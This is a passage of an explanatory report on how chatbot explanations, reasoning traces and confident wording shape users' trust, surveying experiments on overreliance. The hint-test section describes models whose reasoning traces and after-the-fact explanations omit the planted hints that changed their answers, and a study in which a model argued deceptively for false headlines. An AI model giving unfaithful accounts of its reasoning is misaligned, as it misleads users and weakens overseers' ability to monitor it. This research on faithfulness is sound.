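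OpenAI's next collection, published on 6 October, was larger and more mixed, with 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model arranged in 372 families of related results. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the manuscripts came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems, and OpenAI included summaries of the model's reasoning for only 10 of the families. For most results, outsiders can't tell how the model found the proof. They don't need to know this to check a Lean proof, because the program gives the same result however the model found the proof.

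Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* notes that only about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. For the others, readers depended on the people who checked them. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of their release because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). A human referee can easily miss a wrong sign, but it will normally make a formal proof fail.

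Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI also revised fourteen other manuscripts. In the same article, Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, says that OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in his field, number theory, and found seven of them relevant and only one formally verified. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that he is concerned about the unverified results, which are the majority.

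A verified proof supports only the statement that the program checked. In September, OpenAI released a solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, with both a paper and a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge then showed that the two do not correspond. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* says that Hansen believes the Lean code does contain a solution, and that OpenAI thinks its models may have found two different proofs. Anyone who took the Lean certificate as a guarantee of the paper would have been relying on an argument that no computer had checked.

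The block problem has the same limit. Lean could confirm that a = 2 follows from F = ma, F = 4 and m = 2, but not that the surface was frictionless or that the user had copied the force correctly. For the safety of three medicines, nobody has axioms to start a proof from. Most chatbot explanations also lack such axioms, so a person has to judge both the starting claims and the steps.

A proof can also pass the check without anyone understanding it. Melissa Lee, a mathematician at Monash University, wrote that a colleague could not understand the OpenAI manuscript on one of his favourite problems. Hila ranks understanding a proof above taking a theorem from a reliable source. By that ranking, a mathematician in the colleague's position would still have only the weaker justification.

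### What explanations were meant to do

People wanted computers to explain their output long before chatbots existed. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on which antibiotics to give for serious infections. It used several hundred rules of the form "if these findings are present, then there is evidence for this organism". When MYCIN prompted a doctor for information, the doctor could type WHY to see the rule it was trying to apply. After a conclusion, the doctor could type HOW to see the rules that had led to it. Randy Teach and Edward Shortliffe surveyed physicians about such programs in 1981, and the ability to explain advice ranked as the most important requirement.

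MYCIN's explanations were always faithful because they showed the actual rules that the program ran. They were less help in judging whether those rules were right. William Clancey, who worked on the system, later pointed out that a rule against giving tetracycline to children under eight did not include the reason, which is that the drug can discolour their developing teeth. A doctor had to use her own knowledge to decide whether the program should have followed the rule.

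A language model has no such list of rules to print. When a user asks why it gave an answer, it generates more text the same way it generated the answer. This text often contains the reason that MYCIN lacked, such as the effect on teeth. Unlike the rules MYCIN printed, though, that reason is not guaranteed to have influenced the advice.

### Reasons that persuade without informing

People sometimes respond to the form of a reason more than to its content. In an experiment published in 1978 by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, a person asked to go ahead of others at a photocopier. When the person wanted to copy five pages, 60% of people agreed if they were given no reason, 94% if they were told the person was in a rush, and 93% if they were given the empty reason that the person had to make copies. When the person wanted to copy twenty pages, the empty reason made no difference.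 With it or with no reason, 24% agreed, compared with 42% for the real reason. People seem to have considered the content when more was at stake.

In 2019, Malin Eiband and colleagues applied this idea to computers. They gave 30 people a prototype app that recommended meals with a real explanation, a "placebic" explanation that conveyed no information, or no explanation. Placebic and real explanations produced similar levels of trust. But each group had only about ten people, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. It suggests that the question deserves attention, but is weaker evidence that empty explanations work as well as real ones.

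In a 2021 study by Gagan Bansal and colleagues, participants judged the sentiment of reviews and answered questions from a law school entrance test, with advice from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. Explanations made participants more likely to accept the advice, whether or not it was right. Their final decisions were no more accurate with explanations than when they saw only the AI's confidence.

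Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in 2023 that such results occur because few explanations let people verify the answer. In their view, an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it does this. For example, highlighting the words that made a system classify a review as negative does not establish that the review is negative, so the reader still has to read it.

Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested a related idea the same year, using mazes. An AI predicted the correct exit for each maze, and some participants also saw its proposed route drawn on the maze. In a large maze, checking whether a drawn route crosses any walls is far quicker than finding the way out. The explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard to solve but the explanation was easy to check. They made little difference when the maze was simple, because people could solve it themselves. Higher pay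 for right answers also reduced overreliance. Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain from it.

The working in the block problem is like the drawn route, because dividing 4 by 2 is easier than remembering which law applies. An explanation of a labetalol dose is usually more like the highlighted words. It might say that the drug blocks certain receptors, so treatment should start low. This is true, but a lay reader can't easily check it, and it would support a dose of 50 mg as well as one of 100 mg.

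### What a chatbot's explanations do to reliance

Language models explain their answers by default, so researchers have had to remove the explanations to measure their effect. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people eight yes-or-no factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group had answered correctly. Participants saw a prepared reply from a fictitious AI called Theta, which was right half the time, and then gave their own answer. The replies included an explanation of up to about 180 words, three links, both, or neither.

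| The reply contained | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Participants' overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The way the researchers chose the questions made the wrong answers more tempting than the right ones even without explanations, so the meaningful comparisons are down each column. Explanations raised agreement by 11 points when Theta was right and by about 5 when it was wrong. Taken alone, the second increase is small enough to be due to chance, but earlier studies would predict a change in that direction. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, as a useful aid should.

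Participants could not distinguish good explanations from bad ones. On a scale of 1 to 7, they rated how well Theta's reply justified its answer at 5.52 when the answer was right and 5.51 when it was wrong. Explanations also reduced how often they wanted to ask a follow-up question, from about two-thirds of the time without explanations or sources to 28% with an explanation, whether or not Theta was right.

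Sources helped even though 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked gave the right answer 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had links but didn't click. Clicking may have helped, or the people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, but they still gave the wrong answer most of the time. Kim and colleagues found that all the links were real and relevant, which makes them better than many that chatbots provide.

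The best design depends on how often the system is right. In the last column of the table, the system is right 50% of the time, as in the experiment, and accuracy is highest with sources alone. If people behaved in the same way with a system that was right 90% of the time, their accuracy would be about 69% with sources alone, 72% with explanations alone and 74% with both. Accepting every answer would raise it to 90%, so with a highly accurate system, explanations help mainly by discouraging people from rejecting right answers. These figures are only a rough guide, because people would probably behave differently once they learned that the system was usually right.

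Some explanations contradicted themselves. One of Theta's included the false claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave Brazil's population as 213 million and the continent's as 430 million. Another included the claim that skin contains more water than the lungs, but gave 64% for skin and 83% for the lungs. Participants agreed with wrong answers 83.3% of the time when the explanation was consistent, and still agreed 69.7% of the time when it contradicted itself. The contradictions evidently helped participants reject some wrong answers. However, only three of the twelve questions had such explanations, and the researchers did not assign them at random, so other features of these questions may account for some of the difference.

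### Which mistakes readers catch

The gap in the argument about the three medicines is harder to see than a contradiction, which is visible in the text, because a claim is missing. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) compared these kinds of flaw in *Critical or Compliant?*. They showed each of 800 participants one picture and a description of a social situation, with a model's step-by-step reasoning and its verdict on whether the behaviour was acceptable. Some of the reasoning had none of these flaws. In the rest, the researchers had removed a necessary step, added a contradiction or invented a detail.

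| Reasoning | Said it contained an error | Agreement with verdict (1–7) | Trust in the system (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Participants caught contradictions and inventions about two-thirds of the time, but missing steps only 39.4% of the time. That figure probably overstates how many spotted the gap, since 15.5% also reported an error where there was none. Park and colleagues acknowledge that some readers may have considered the missing step too obvious to need stating, which would be reasonable and not a failure of attention. But missing steps were also the most common flaw in the unedited reasoning that the researchers collected from six models.

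People who missed a flaw in the reasoning trusted the system about as much as people who had seen reasoning without flaws, with average ratings of 3.12 and 3.23. Those who noticed a flaw gave an average rating of 1.99. Finding the flaw may have lowered their trust, or people who already disagreed with the verdict may have looked harder for something wrong. The second explanation is quite likely because the questions were moral ones, on which participants already had views.

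Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the reasoning by adding words such as "might" and "seems" or "definitely" and "clearly". Participants reported an error in 50.4% of cases with hedged wording, 47.0% with the original wording and 40.5% with confident wording. Trust and agreement hardly changed. The researchers take this to mean that people scrutinize confident reasoning less. But the three percentages apparently include reasoning without errors, because they average about 46%, which is close to the average for all four kinds of reasoning and well below the 58% for the flawed kinds. Confident wording may therefore have made people less ready to report an error in any reasoning, flawed or not, and not only worse at finding real errors.

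A reader could ask a second chatbot to look for a missing step. When Park and colleagues tested this, models caught 31% of missing steps when asked a general question about errors, and 79% when the prompt described the types of error. In both cases they raised false alarms on 20% of clean reasoning. When asked specifically about missing steps, they caught 90% but raised false alarms on half of the clean reasoning. The specific question is probably still worth asking for the reader with three medicines, because a false alarm would only give her one more thing to mention to a pharmacist.

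### When the reader knows something the system does not

An explanation may sway a reader even when she knows a fact that undermines it. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, had 752 people act as hiring managers. Participants judged candidates from ratings of education and experience, made a first decision alone, and then saw the recommendation of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some also saw a short or long version of its reasoning. In the second half, participants also received a personality rating, which counted for more than either of the other two. The researchers told them that the AI did not have this rating.

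Without the reasoning, participants' final decisions in the second half matched the AI's recommendation 77.3% of the time. This rose to 81.3% with the short version and 81.7% with the long one. The long version set out three lines of reasoning instead of one, but the additional argument made no measurable difference. The personality rating improved accuracy by 18.2 points for people who saw no reasoning, 16.2 points with the short version and 15.0 points with the long one.

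The researchers conclude that displayed reasoning leads people to use less of what they know. The gain may have been smaller partly because the reasoning had already made participants modestly more accurate in the first half, when they and the AI had the same facts, which left less room to improve. The rise of about four points in agreement is harder to explain this way. The reasoning could not have made up for the missing rating. Similarly, a patient who has not told a chatbot about her heart condition should give little weight to even an excellent argument that labetalol is safe for her.

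Explanations can do more damage when someone designs them to mislead. Valdemar Danry and colleagues had a language model argue that true news headlines were false and false ones were true. These deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest explanations did, and more than a false verdict without any explanation. They were less convincing when the reasons had no logical bearing on the verdict. People evidently examine explanations to some extent, which is consistent with how Kim and colleagues' participants reacted to contradictions. But when an argument for a false conclusion is well made, people can't find the error unless they know or look up the facts.

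*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) examined that situation in an experiment where participants could not verify the solution. Reasoning traces and explanations written after the answer both made people more likely to accept the answer, whether or not it was correct. Only "dual" explanations, which give both sides, made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This agrees with Fok and Weld's argument about verification and suggests a partial remedy. A user who can't check the chatbot's case for an answer can at least compare it with the case against. She could ask for the strongest reasons against taking the three medicines together, and might then learn that the documents on single pairs do not settle the matter. Like any rebuttal a chatbot writes on request, this one is useful mainly for the claims it gives her to look up.

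### Testing faithfulness with a planted hint

Many users think a chatbot's explanation describes how it actually reached its answer. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people use ChatGPT, and nine regarded its replies as at least partly faithful accounts of this process. Step-by-step working and citations encouraged this impression. Three participants who knew a lot about language models rejected the idea outright, and one thought training had merely taught ChatGPT to produce text that looks like an explanation.

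Nobody can tell whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it, because an unfaithful one may look the same. Researchers therefore change something they know will affect the answer and check whether the explanation mentions it. Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question about the starting dose of labetalol and picks 100 mg. The tester asks again, adding that a professor believes the answer is 500 mg, and the model now picks 500 mg. If its displayed reasoning discusses blood pressure and receptors but never mentions the professor, it has left out what changed the answer.

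After many such questions, the tester can calculate

faithfulness rate = traces that mention using the hint / answers that switched to the hinted option

If the hint changed 200 answers and 50 of the traces mentioned using it, the rate would be 25%. The tester also has to allow for answers that would have changed without the hint.

Miles Turpin and colleagues established the approach in 2023. In one test, they gave models sample questions in which the correct option was always (A), and the models then chose (A) more often on new questions. Their explanations justified the choice without mentioning the pattern. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to reasoning models in 2025. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. Newer models have since replaced both, so the exact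 rates are a poor guide to current chatbots.

In a more recent study, *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers inserted the hint into the reasoning trace itself, as if the model had written it, and let the model continue to an answer. Across 45,000 samples from three reasoning models, the inserted hints reliably changed the answers. When the researchers asked the models to explain the change, more than 90% of the explanations for the most extreme hints did not mention the inserted text.

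The first result means that the contents of a trace can change the model's answer, so the trace is more than an addition to an answer already settled. The second result is a reason to trust explanations that models give afterwards less than the trace. When a user asks "how did you get that?", the model writes new text, which may leave out whatever affected the answer.

Hint tests are also limited, because they detect only one omission, which the tester has planted. A trace may leave out the professor but be accurate about everything else, or mention the professor but omit another influence that nobody thought to test. Researchers also measure faithfulness in other ways, and Sun's thesis includes a framework for checking whether the existing measures are reliable. For now, a reader can reasonably treat a trace as partial evidence of how the answer came about. A serious mistake in the trace,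 such as "acceleration equals mass times force", is a good reason to doubt the answer, but the absence of visible mistakes is a much weaker reason to believe it.

Traces are also hard to read. *ReTrace* (2025) describes a tool that displays a long trace as a diagram of its steps. Participants found it demanding to verify an answer from the raw text, but the diagram let them see how the steps connected. One said that trust comes from understanding how the system got its result. The tool makes it easier to check whether the steps support the answer. It cannot reveal an influence that the trace left out, so a clear diagram of an unfaithful trace could mislead a reader into thinking she knows how the model reached its answer.

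### Visible "thinking" without reasoning

Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) point out in *Watching AI Think* that commercial chatbots increasingly display short statements of their aims, such as being supportive, while a user waits. These statements are not reasoning. They give no reasons for the answer and have no steps to check, so the test of soundness does not apply to them.

To test the effect of such statements, Cox and colleagues asked 234 people to tell a chatbot about a habit they wanted to change and about a situation that had upset them. One group saw only the chatbot's advice. The others first spent five seconds viewing a "thinking" panel that emphasised either emotional support or expertise. A typical statement about expertise was that the chatbot aimed to rely on evidence-based strategies and findings from psychology.

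Participants who saw statements about expertise gave an average rating of 71.6 on a 0-to-100 scale that combined feeling understood with trust, compared with 61.7 for those who saw no panel. Those who saw emotional statements averaged 65.4, which was not clearly different from the no-panel group. Three of the four questions behind this score were about whether the chatbot understood the user and only one was about trust, so the effect on trust alone could be larger or smaller. Competence ratings did not differ significantly between the groups. The five-second pause may also have contributed, because several participants took it as a sign that the chatbot was considering their problem carefully.

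The experiment had no right or wrong answers, so it can't show whether the panel would lead people to accept bad advice. But participants' comments about the panel resemble the response to Eiband and colleagues' placebic explanations. One person who had seen the statements about expertise said they confirmed that the information came from what the chatbot considered reliable sources. In fact, the researchers had separately instructed the model to emphasise its expertise in the panel, and they used the same prompt to generate the advice for every group.

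## Testing how confident wording changes users' trust

The panel about a chatbot's expertise raised participants' ratings without adding any support for the advice. Confident wording can have a similar effect. "The starting dose of labetalol is 100 mg twice daily" sounds surer than "I think the starting dose may be 100 mg twice daily", but both give the same figure, which a reader could check in the same leaflet. Experiments on how such wording affects what people believe and do have had very different results. In one, participants' choices depended almost entirely on a few words at the start of the answer, while in a much larger one, signs of high or low confidence made very little difference.

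### Holding the answer fixed

To isolate the effect of wording, a researcher keeps an answer's content the same and changes only how confidently it is worded. She randomly assigns participants to a confident or a hedged version, so any difference in their reactions, beyond chance, comes from the wording. She also needs a right and a wrong answer in each version.

| Wording | Accept 100 mg (right) | Accept 500 mg (wrong) |
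|---|---|---|
| "The starting dose is…" | 80% | 70% |
| "I'm not sure, but the starting dose may be…" | 60% | 50% |

The hedge has reduced overreliance by 20 points and increased underreliance by 20 points. People have become more suspicious, but no better at telling the doses apart. A simple measure of the benefit is

benefit of hedging = fall in acceptance of wrong answers − fall in acceptance of right answers

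which is zero here. If acceptance had fallen to 30% for the wrong dose and only to 75% for the right one, perhaps because the hedge prompted people to open the leaflet, the benefit would be 40 − 5 = 35 points. A study that reports only how often people agreed with the chatbot cannot distinguish these cases. The researcher should also measure trust and reliance separately.

The researcher pairs each tone equally often with right and wrong answers, so tone doesn't indicate accuracy within the experiment. Participants who respond to tone anyway may be applying a rule that works fairly well with people.

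### Why confidence counts as evidence among people

People take a speaker's confidence as a sign of knowledge, a rule psychologists call the confidence heuristic. In a 2004 study by Paul Price and Eric Stone, participants compared two fictitious financial advisers who forecast whether stocks would rise. They tended to prefer the adviser who gave more extreme probabilities, and to think he knew more, although he was overconfident and the other was well calibrated.

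The heuristic can mislead, then, but it has a sensible basis. Hearing someone sound sure should change the odds that she is right as follows:

P(right | sure) / P(wrong | sure) = [P(right) / P(wrong)] × [P(sure | right) / P(sure | wrong)]

Suppose a pharmacist sounds sure 90% of the time when she is right and 30% of the time when she is wrong. She is then three times as likely to sound sure when she is right, so a listener who began with even odds should think there is a 75% chance that she is right after hearing her sound sure. If she sounded sure every time, her tone should not change the listener's estimate.

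People also lose more credibility for a mistake if they were confident about it, which gives them a reason not to bluff. In a 2007 study by Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues, participants at first found a confident witness more credible than a hesitant one. But when participants learned that a witness had made a mistake, the witness's credibility suffered more if the witness had been sure of the mistaken detail, and the hesitant witness could end up more credible.

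Users have less reason to trust a chatbot's confident tone than a pharmacist's. In Tao and colleagues' tests, GPT-5's ordinary wording did not indicate which of its answers were right. The social penalty for being confidently wrong is also weak, because it depends on the user discovering the mistake, remembering how sure the answer sounded and trusting the system less next time. Even then, losing a user's trust might lead a pharmacist to hedge the next answer, but it gives the model no immediate reason to do so.

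### Reliance on a few opening words

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) studied how people interpret a chatbot's expressions of confidence. They had 25 Americans play a trivia game with a fictitious AI agent called Marvin. The questions asked for national capitals, chosen because few people know them. Participants saw only the opening words of Marvin's answer, such as "I think it's…", and chose between relying on it and looking up the answer later. The researchers took the phrases from the output of GPT, Claude and Llama models.

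| Opening words | Chose to rely on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "Maybe it's" | 16% |
| "I think it's" | 44% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I believe it's" | 64% |
| "I'm sure it's" | 88% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

With 25 people, each person accounts for 4 percentage points, so the percentages for individual phrases are rough. Reliance on three versions of "I am not confident, maybe it's", which differed at most by a contraction, was 0%, 8% and 20%. The overall pattern is much more certain, with participants relying on confident phrases 89.4% of the time and on hedged ones 9.5% of the time.

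Plain statements such as "The answer is…" scored 86.3%, almost as high as explicit claims of certainty. Participants evidently took the absence of a hedge as a sign of confidence. This result may matter more to chatbot users than the results for the other phrases, because chatbots seldom hedge unless someone asks them to. A reader can therefore think a chatbot is certain about 500 mg of labetalol even if it never says so.

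The test was bound to produce large effects, though. Participants did not know the capital, could not see Marvin's answer and could look up the capital without penalty, so they had almost nothing but the phrase to base their decision on. The percentages show how people interpret the phrases alone, whereas someone reading a full answer can also consider its content.

### Learning from confident mistakes

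Zhou and colleagues also tested what happens when people find out whether the answers are right. New groups of 25 played 50 rounds, this time seeing Marvin's full answer, which was wrong half the time, and getting feedback after each decision. Players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero for looking the answer up.

In one group, Marvin's confident answers were always right and its hedged answers always wrong. Participants soon learned to rely on the confident answers and reject the hedged ones, and made the right choice 97% of the time. In a second group, five of the answers in the first 20 rounds were confident but wrong. Participants relied on 81% of the confident answers in those rounds, although only 66% were right.

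The researchers call this overreliance, and it was whenever a player accepted a wrong answer, but as a policy it was reasonable. The game's scoring is the same as Kalai and colleagues' rule for a 50% confidence target, so relying on an answer raises the expected score whenever the answer is more likely to be right than wrong. Since 66% of the confident answers were right, a player who couldn't tell which were wrong would have done best to accept them all. If the penalty for a wrong answer had been 3 points, as might be appropriate for a wrong dose, the player should have looked up every one.

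The confident mistakes also left participants less able to use Marvin's wording correctly later. In the last 30 rounds, the wording was again a perfect guide, but these participants made the right choice only 86% of the time. A third group, which had seen Marvin hedge five right answers in the first 20 rounds, reached 98% once the wording became reliable, so unnecessary doubt seems to have done no lasting harm. This contrast resembles Tenney and colleagues' result. The groups were small, however, and the exact scores are probably too high because the researchers excluded the worst-performing fifth of participants. Participants also got feedback after every answer, which few chatbot users get.

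### The same phrases in other languages

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025), bilingual participants played a similar game in English and in French, German or Japanese, with 45 people in each language group. The researchers also studied how models express confidence in Mandarin, but didn't test reliance in that language because the models produced too few hedges.

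They estimated the risk of accepting a confident mistake by multiplying two rates:

overreliance risk = P(user relies | confident phrase) × P(answer is wrong | confident phrase)

These are the results for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

| Language | Relied on confident phrases | Confident answers that were wrong | Overreliance risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 66.3% | 11.3% | 7.5% |
| French | 54.5% | 16.0% | 8.7% |
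| German | 61.9% | 15.4% | 9.6% |
| Japanese | 78.9% | 14.9% | 11.7% |

GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese than in English, but participants were also more willing to rely on Japanese answers that began with a hedge than on English ones, so the extra hedging may not protect users. Where speakers routinely hedge out of politeness or habit, a hedge is a weaker sign of doubt. Developers cannot assume that a well-tested English warning will work equally well when translated into Japanese.

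The risk figures are rough estimates, despite their decimal places. They multiply error rates on exam questions by reliance rates on geography questions, for which participants again saw only the start of each answer. This assumes that people are as likely to accept a confident answer when it is wrong as when it is right, but someone who saw the full answer might catch some mistakes. The English reliance rate is also much lower than the 89.4% in the earlier game. The participants and phrases were different, so neither figure is a general rate of reliance on confident wording.

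### Hedges in complete answers

In a 2024 experiment called *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested hedges in complete answers. The 404 participants answered medical questions, most with help from a fictitious AI search engine. When its answers included first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but…", participants were less confident in the system, agreed with it less often and got more questions right. Further analysis suggested that they got more right because they accepted fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some.

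Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but…" had similar but weaker effects, which were not statistically significant. This doesn't show that first-person hedges work better, because two effects of nearly the same true size can fall on either side of the threshold for significance. A difference is plausible, though, because users may take "I'm not sure" as a comment on the answer, but "it's not clear" as meaning that medical science has not settled the question.

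*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared users' confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence, measured from its token probabilities. The study used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. In the first part, 122 people read questions with the models' answers and explanations in their ordinary wording, and estimated the probability that each answer was right.

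The models' own confidence separated right from wrong answers fairly well, with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.78. The participants' estimates scored only 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is chance. The text evidently did not give readers all of the models' information about which answers were doubtful. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better at judging the answers.

Participants also generally thought the models were more accurate than they were. This may be partly because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence. The models got only 50% to 63% of the questions right, so a participant who expected the models' usual accuracy would have seemed to trust them too much.

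In the second part, another 179 people saw answers that expressed low, medium or high confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure"), with a long explanation, a short one or none. Participants' confidence in the answers rose with each step up in expressed confidence, and also with length. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while answers with no explanation had about nine. The extra text did not help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Across the three models, the average AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

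Length may persuade because people treat it as a sign of effort or knowledge. In a 1984 experiment by Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, students who would not be affected by a proposal were more persuaded by nine arguments than by three, even when the arguments were weak. Students who expected to be affected paid more attention to quality, and additional weak arguments made them less favourable towards the proposal. Participants in a paid study of trivia answers are more like the unaffected students. A patient about to take a drug may read more carefully, but she can't tell whether 500 mg is the right dose just by reading carefully.

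When Steyvers and colleagues asked the models to write longer explanations that expressed uncertainty, the reasoning sometimes changed along with the tone. In a question about two carts that collide and stick together, the confident explanation correctly gave the carts the same velocity afterwards, while a hedged one said they might move in different directions, which is impossible. Readers may have doubted such an answer because of its reasoning rather than its tone. The answers with no explanation avoid this problem because they differed only in the statement of confidence.

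The researchers then used their data to simulate a chatbot whose wording matched its confidence. They kept only the ratings of answers where this was already the case, such as those that said "I am not sure" when the model's confidence was low. In this subset, users' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Participants also gave their own answers to the multiple-choice questions, but these were no more accurate. A hedge could alert them to a probable mistake, but they did not know the right answer and had nowhere to look it up. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. A well-placed hedge would be more useful to the labetalol reader, because she can check the leaflet.

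### A large experiment with small effects

Warren and colleagues tested confidence indicators on 5,151 American adults who used chatbots at least monthly. Each person spent at least 30 seconds on one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about plant care, physics or the blood pressure drug labetalol. Some participants saw a right answer and others a wrong one. Many saw an indicator of high or low confidence, which the researchers had assigned regardless of whether the answer was right. The indicator was a small label, a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), or source icons with a sentence suggesting that the sources agreed or disagreed. Other participants saw source icons alone or no indicator.

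People who saw an indication of high confidence rated accuracy 3.77 out of 5 on average, while those who saw an indication of low confidence rated it 3.62. These averages combine all four types of indicator. In a sample this large, the difference is clearly more than chance, but it is small. If one person were picked at random from each group, the one who had seen high confidence would give the higher rating only about 55% of the time. Even the low-confidence average was on the accurate side of the scale.

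Whether the answer was right influenced people only slightly, about as much as the arbitrary sign of confidence did. In the same analysis, right answers averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62.

Participants then learned whether the answer was right and rated their trust in the chatbot again. Their trust no longer differed significantly between the types of indicator, but they trusted the chatbot far more after right answers than after wrong ones. This makes sense, because someone who knows that 500 mg is wrong no longer needs a label showing how likely it is to be right.

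The penalty that Tenney and colleagues observed appeared only weakly. Averaged over right and wrong answers, trust fell by 0.57 points among people who had seen high confidence and by 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence. Warren and colleagues conclude that confident errors are especially harmful to trust. But part of the difference may arise because high confidence had raised people's initial trust, so it had further to fall.

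Trust was lowest for the medical answers. Warren and colleagues suggest that the confidence indicators also had less effect on this topic, but when they analysed perceived accuracy, they found no significant evidence that the effect of high or low confidence depended on the topic.

### What people take "confidence" to mean

Some participants may have been unsure what the indicators meant. Before the experiment, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight people, all under 30, who interpreted confidence in several ways. Some changed their interpretation during the interview. The table applies four of these interpretations to a reply about labetalol that gives several doses and is labelled "85% confident".

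| Reading of "85% confident" | What the reader might conclude |
|---|---|
| There is an 85% chance that the answer is right | The answer may be wrong, so it needs checking |
| 85% of the reply is accurate | One of the doses may be wrong, but the rest are right |
| 85% of the reply comes from the source it cites | The reply is mostly as reliable as that source |
| The system has already checked the answer | There is no need to check it again |

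Only the first reading matches what researchers normally measure when they test calibration. Even a perfectly calibrated number could mislead someone who thinks the label means the system has checked the answer. Several interviewees wanted to know what the number was based on, and one suggested highlighting the doubtful parts of a reply.

The interviewees' preferences and predictions also differed from the experiment's results. Most preferred percentages to labels such as "high confidence" because numbers seemed more exact, but in the experiment percentages produced the lowest initial trust. Lower trust is not necessarily a fault, since the aim is for trust to match accuracy. One interviewee expected to be "very mad" at a confident wrong answer and said they would probably stop using AI. In the experiment, trust fell only slightly more after high confidence, though the experiment could not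 show whether anyone stopped using chatbots.

### Why the effects differ so much

| Experiment | What people saw | What they did | Effect of expressed confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues, first test | Opening words of answers to 106 questions | Chose to rely on the answer or look it up | Reliance of 9.5% with hedges and 89.4% with confident phrases |
| Steyvers and colleagues, second part | Complete answers to 40 questions | Estimated the probability that each was right | Confidence in the answer rose at each of three levels |
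| Warren and colleagues | One complete answer | Rated its accuracy from 1 to 5 | Average of 3.62 with low confidence and 3.77 with high |

The results probably differ largely because participants had different amounts of other information to judge by. In the trivia game, they had little except the phrase to base their choice on. Warren and colleagues' participants could read the whole answer, and some would have known that a snake plant doesn't need water every day. The answer's wording also stayed equally confident in most conditions, and only a label beneath it indicated doubt. Readers may take "low confidence" under a calm, professional statement of a dose as a routine disclaimer.

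Another likely reason is that people who read 106 phrases in a row can compare them, while people who see a single label have nothing to compare it with. Those who read all the phrases will almost certainly notice that they differ in confidence, and may guess that the researchers want them to respond to the difference.

The difference in outcome measures explains only part of the gap between the results. A small change in belief can have a larger effect on choices, because it can change what undecided people do. But if ratings follow a roughly bell-shaped distribution, the 0.15-point difference could move only about 7% of people across any fixed threshold for using an answer, far short of the 80-point difference in the trivia game. Warren and colleagues' participants also had nothing to decide, so they may have paid less attention to the labels than people with a real question would.

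Feedback can either remove the effect of wording or strengthen it, depending on what it teaches people. Once people learn whether an answer is true, they no longer need its label to judge it, but feedback over many rounds can teach them whether confidence is a useful guide to the next answer, as it did for Zhou and colleagues' participants.

Ordinary chatbot use falls somewhere between these experiments. A user sees the complete answer, often without knowing enough to judge it, and seldom gets prompt feedback. A lay reader has little basis for judging an answer about labetalol, so confident wording could influence her more than it would for a physics problem she can work through. But confident wording does not always have a large effect, even when people see a complete argument. *Critical or Compliant?* found that words such as "definitely" in a model's moral reasoning hardly changed people's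 trust.

### Context, fluency and flattery

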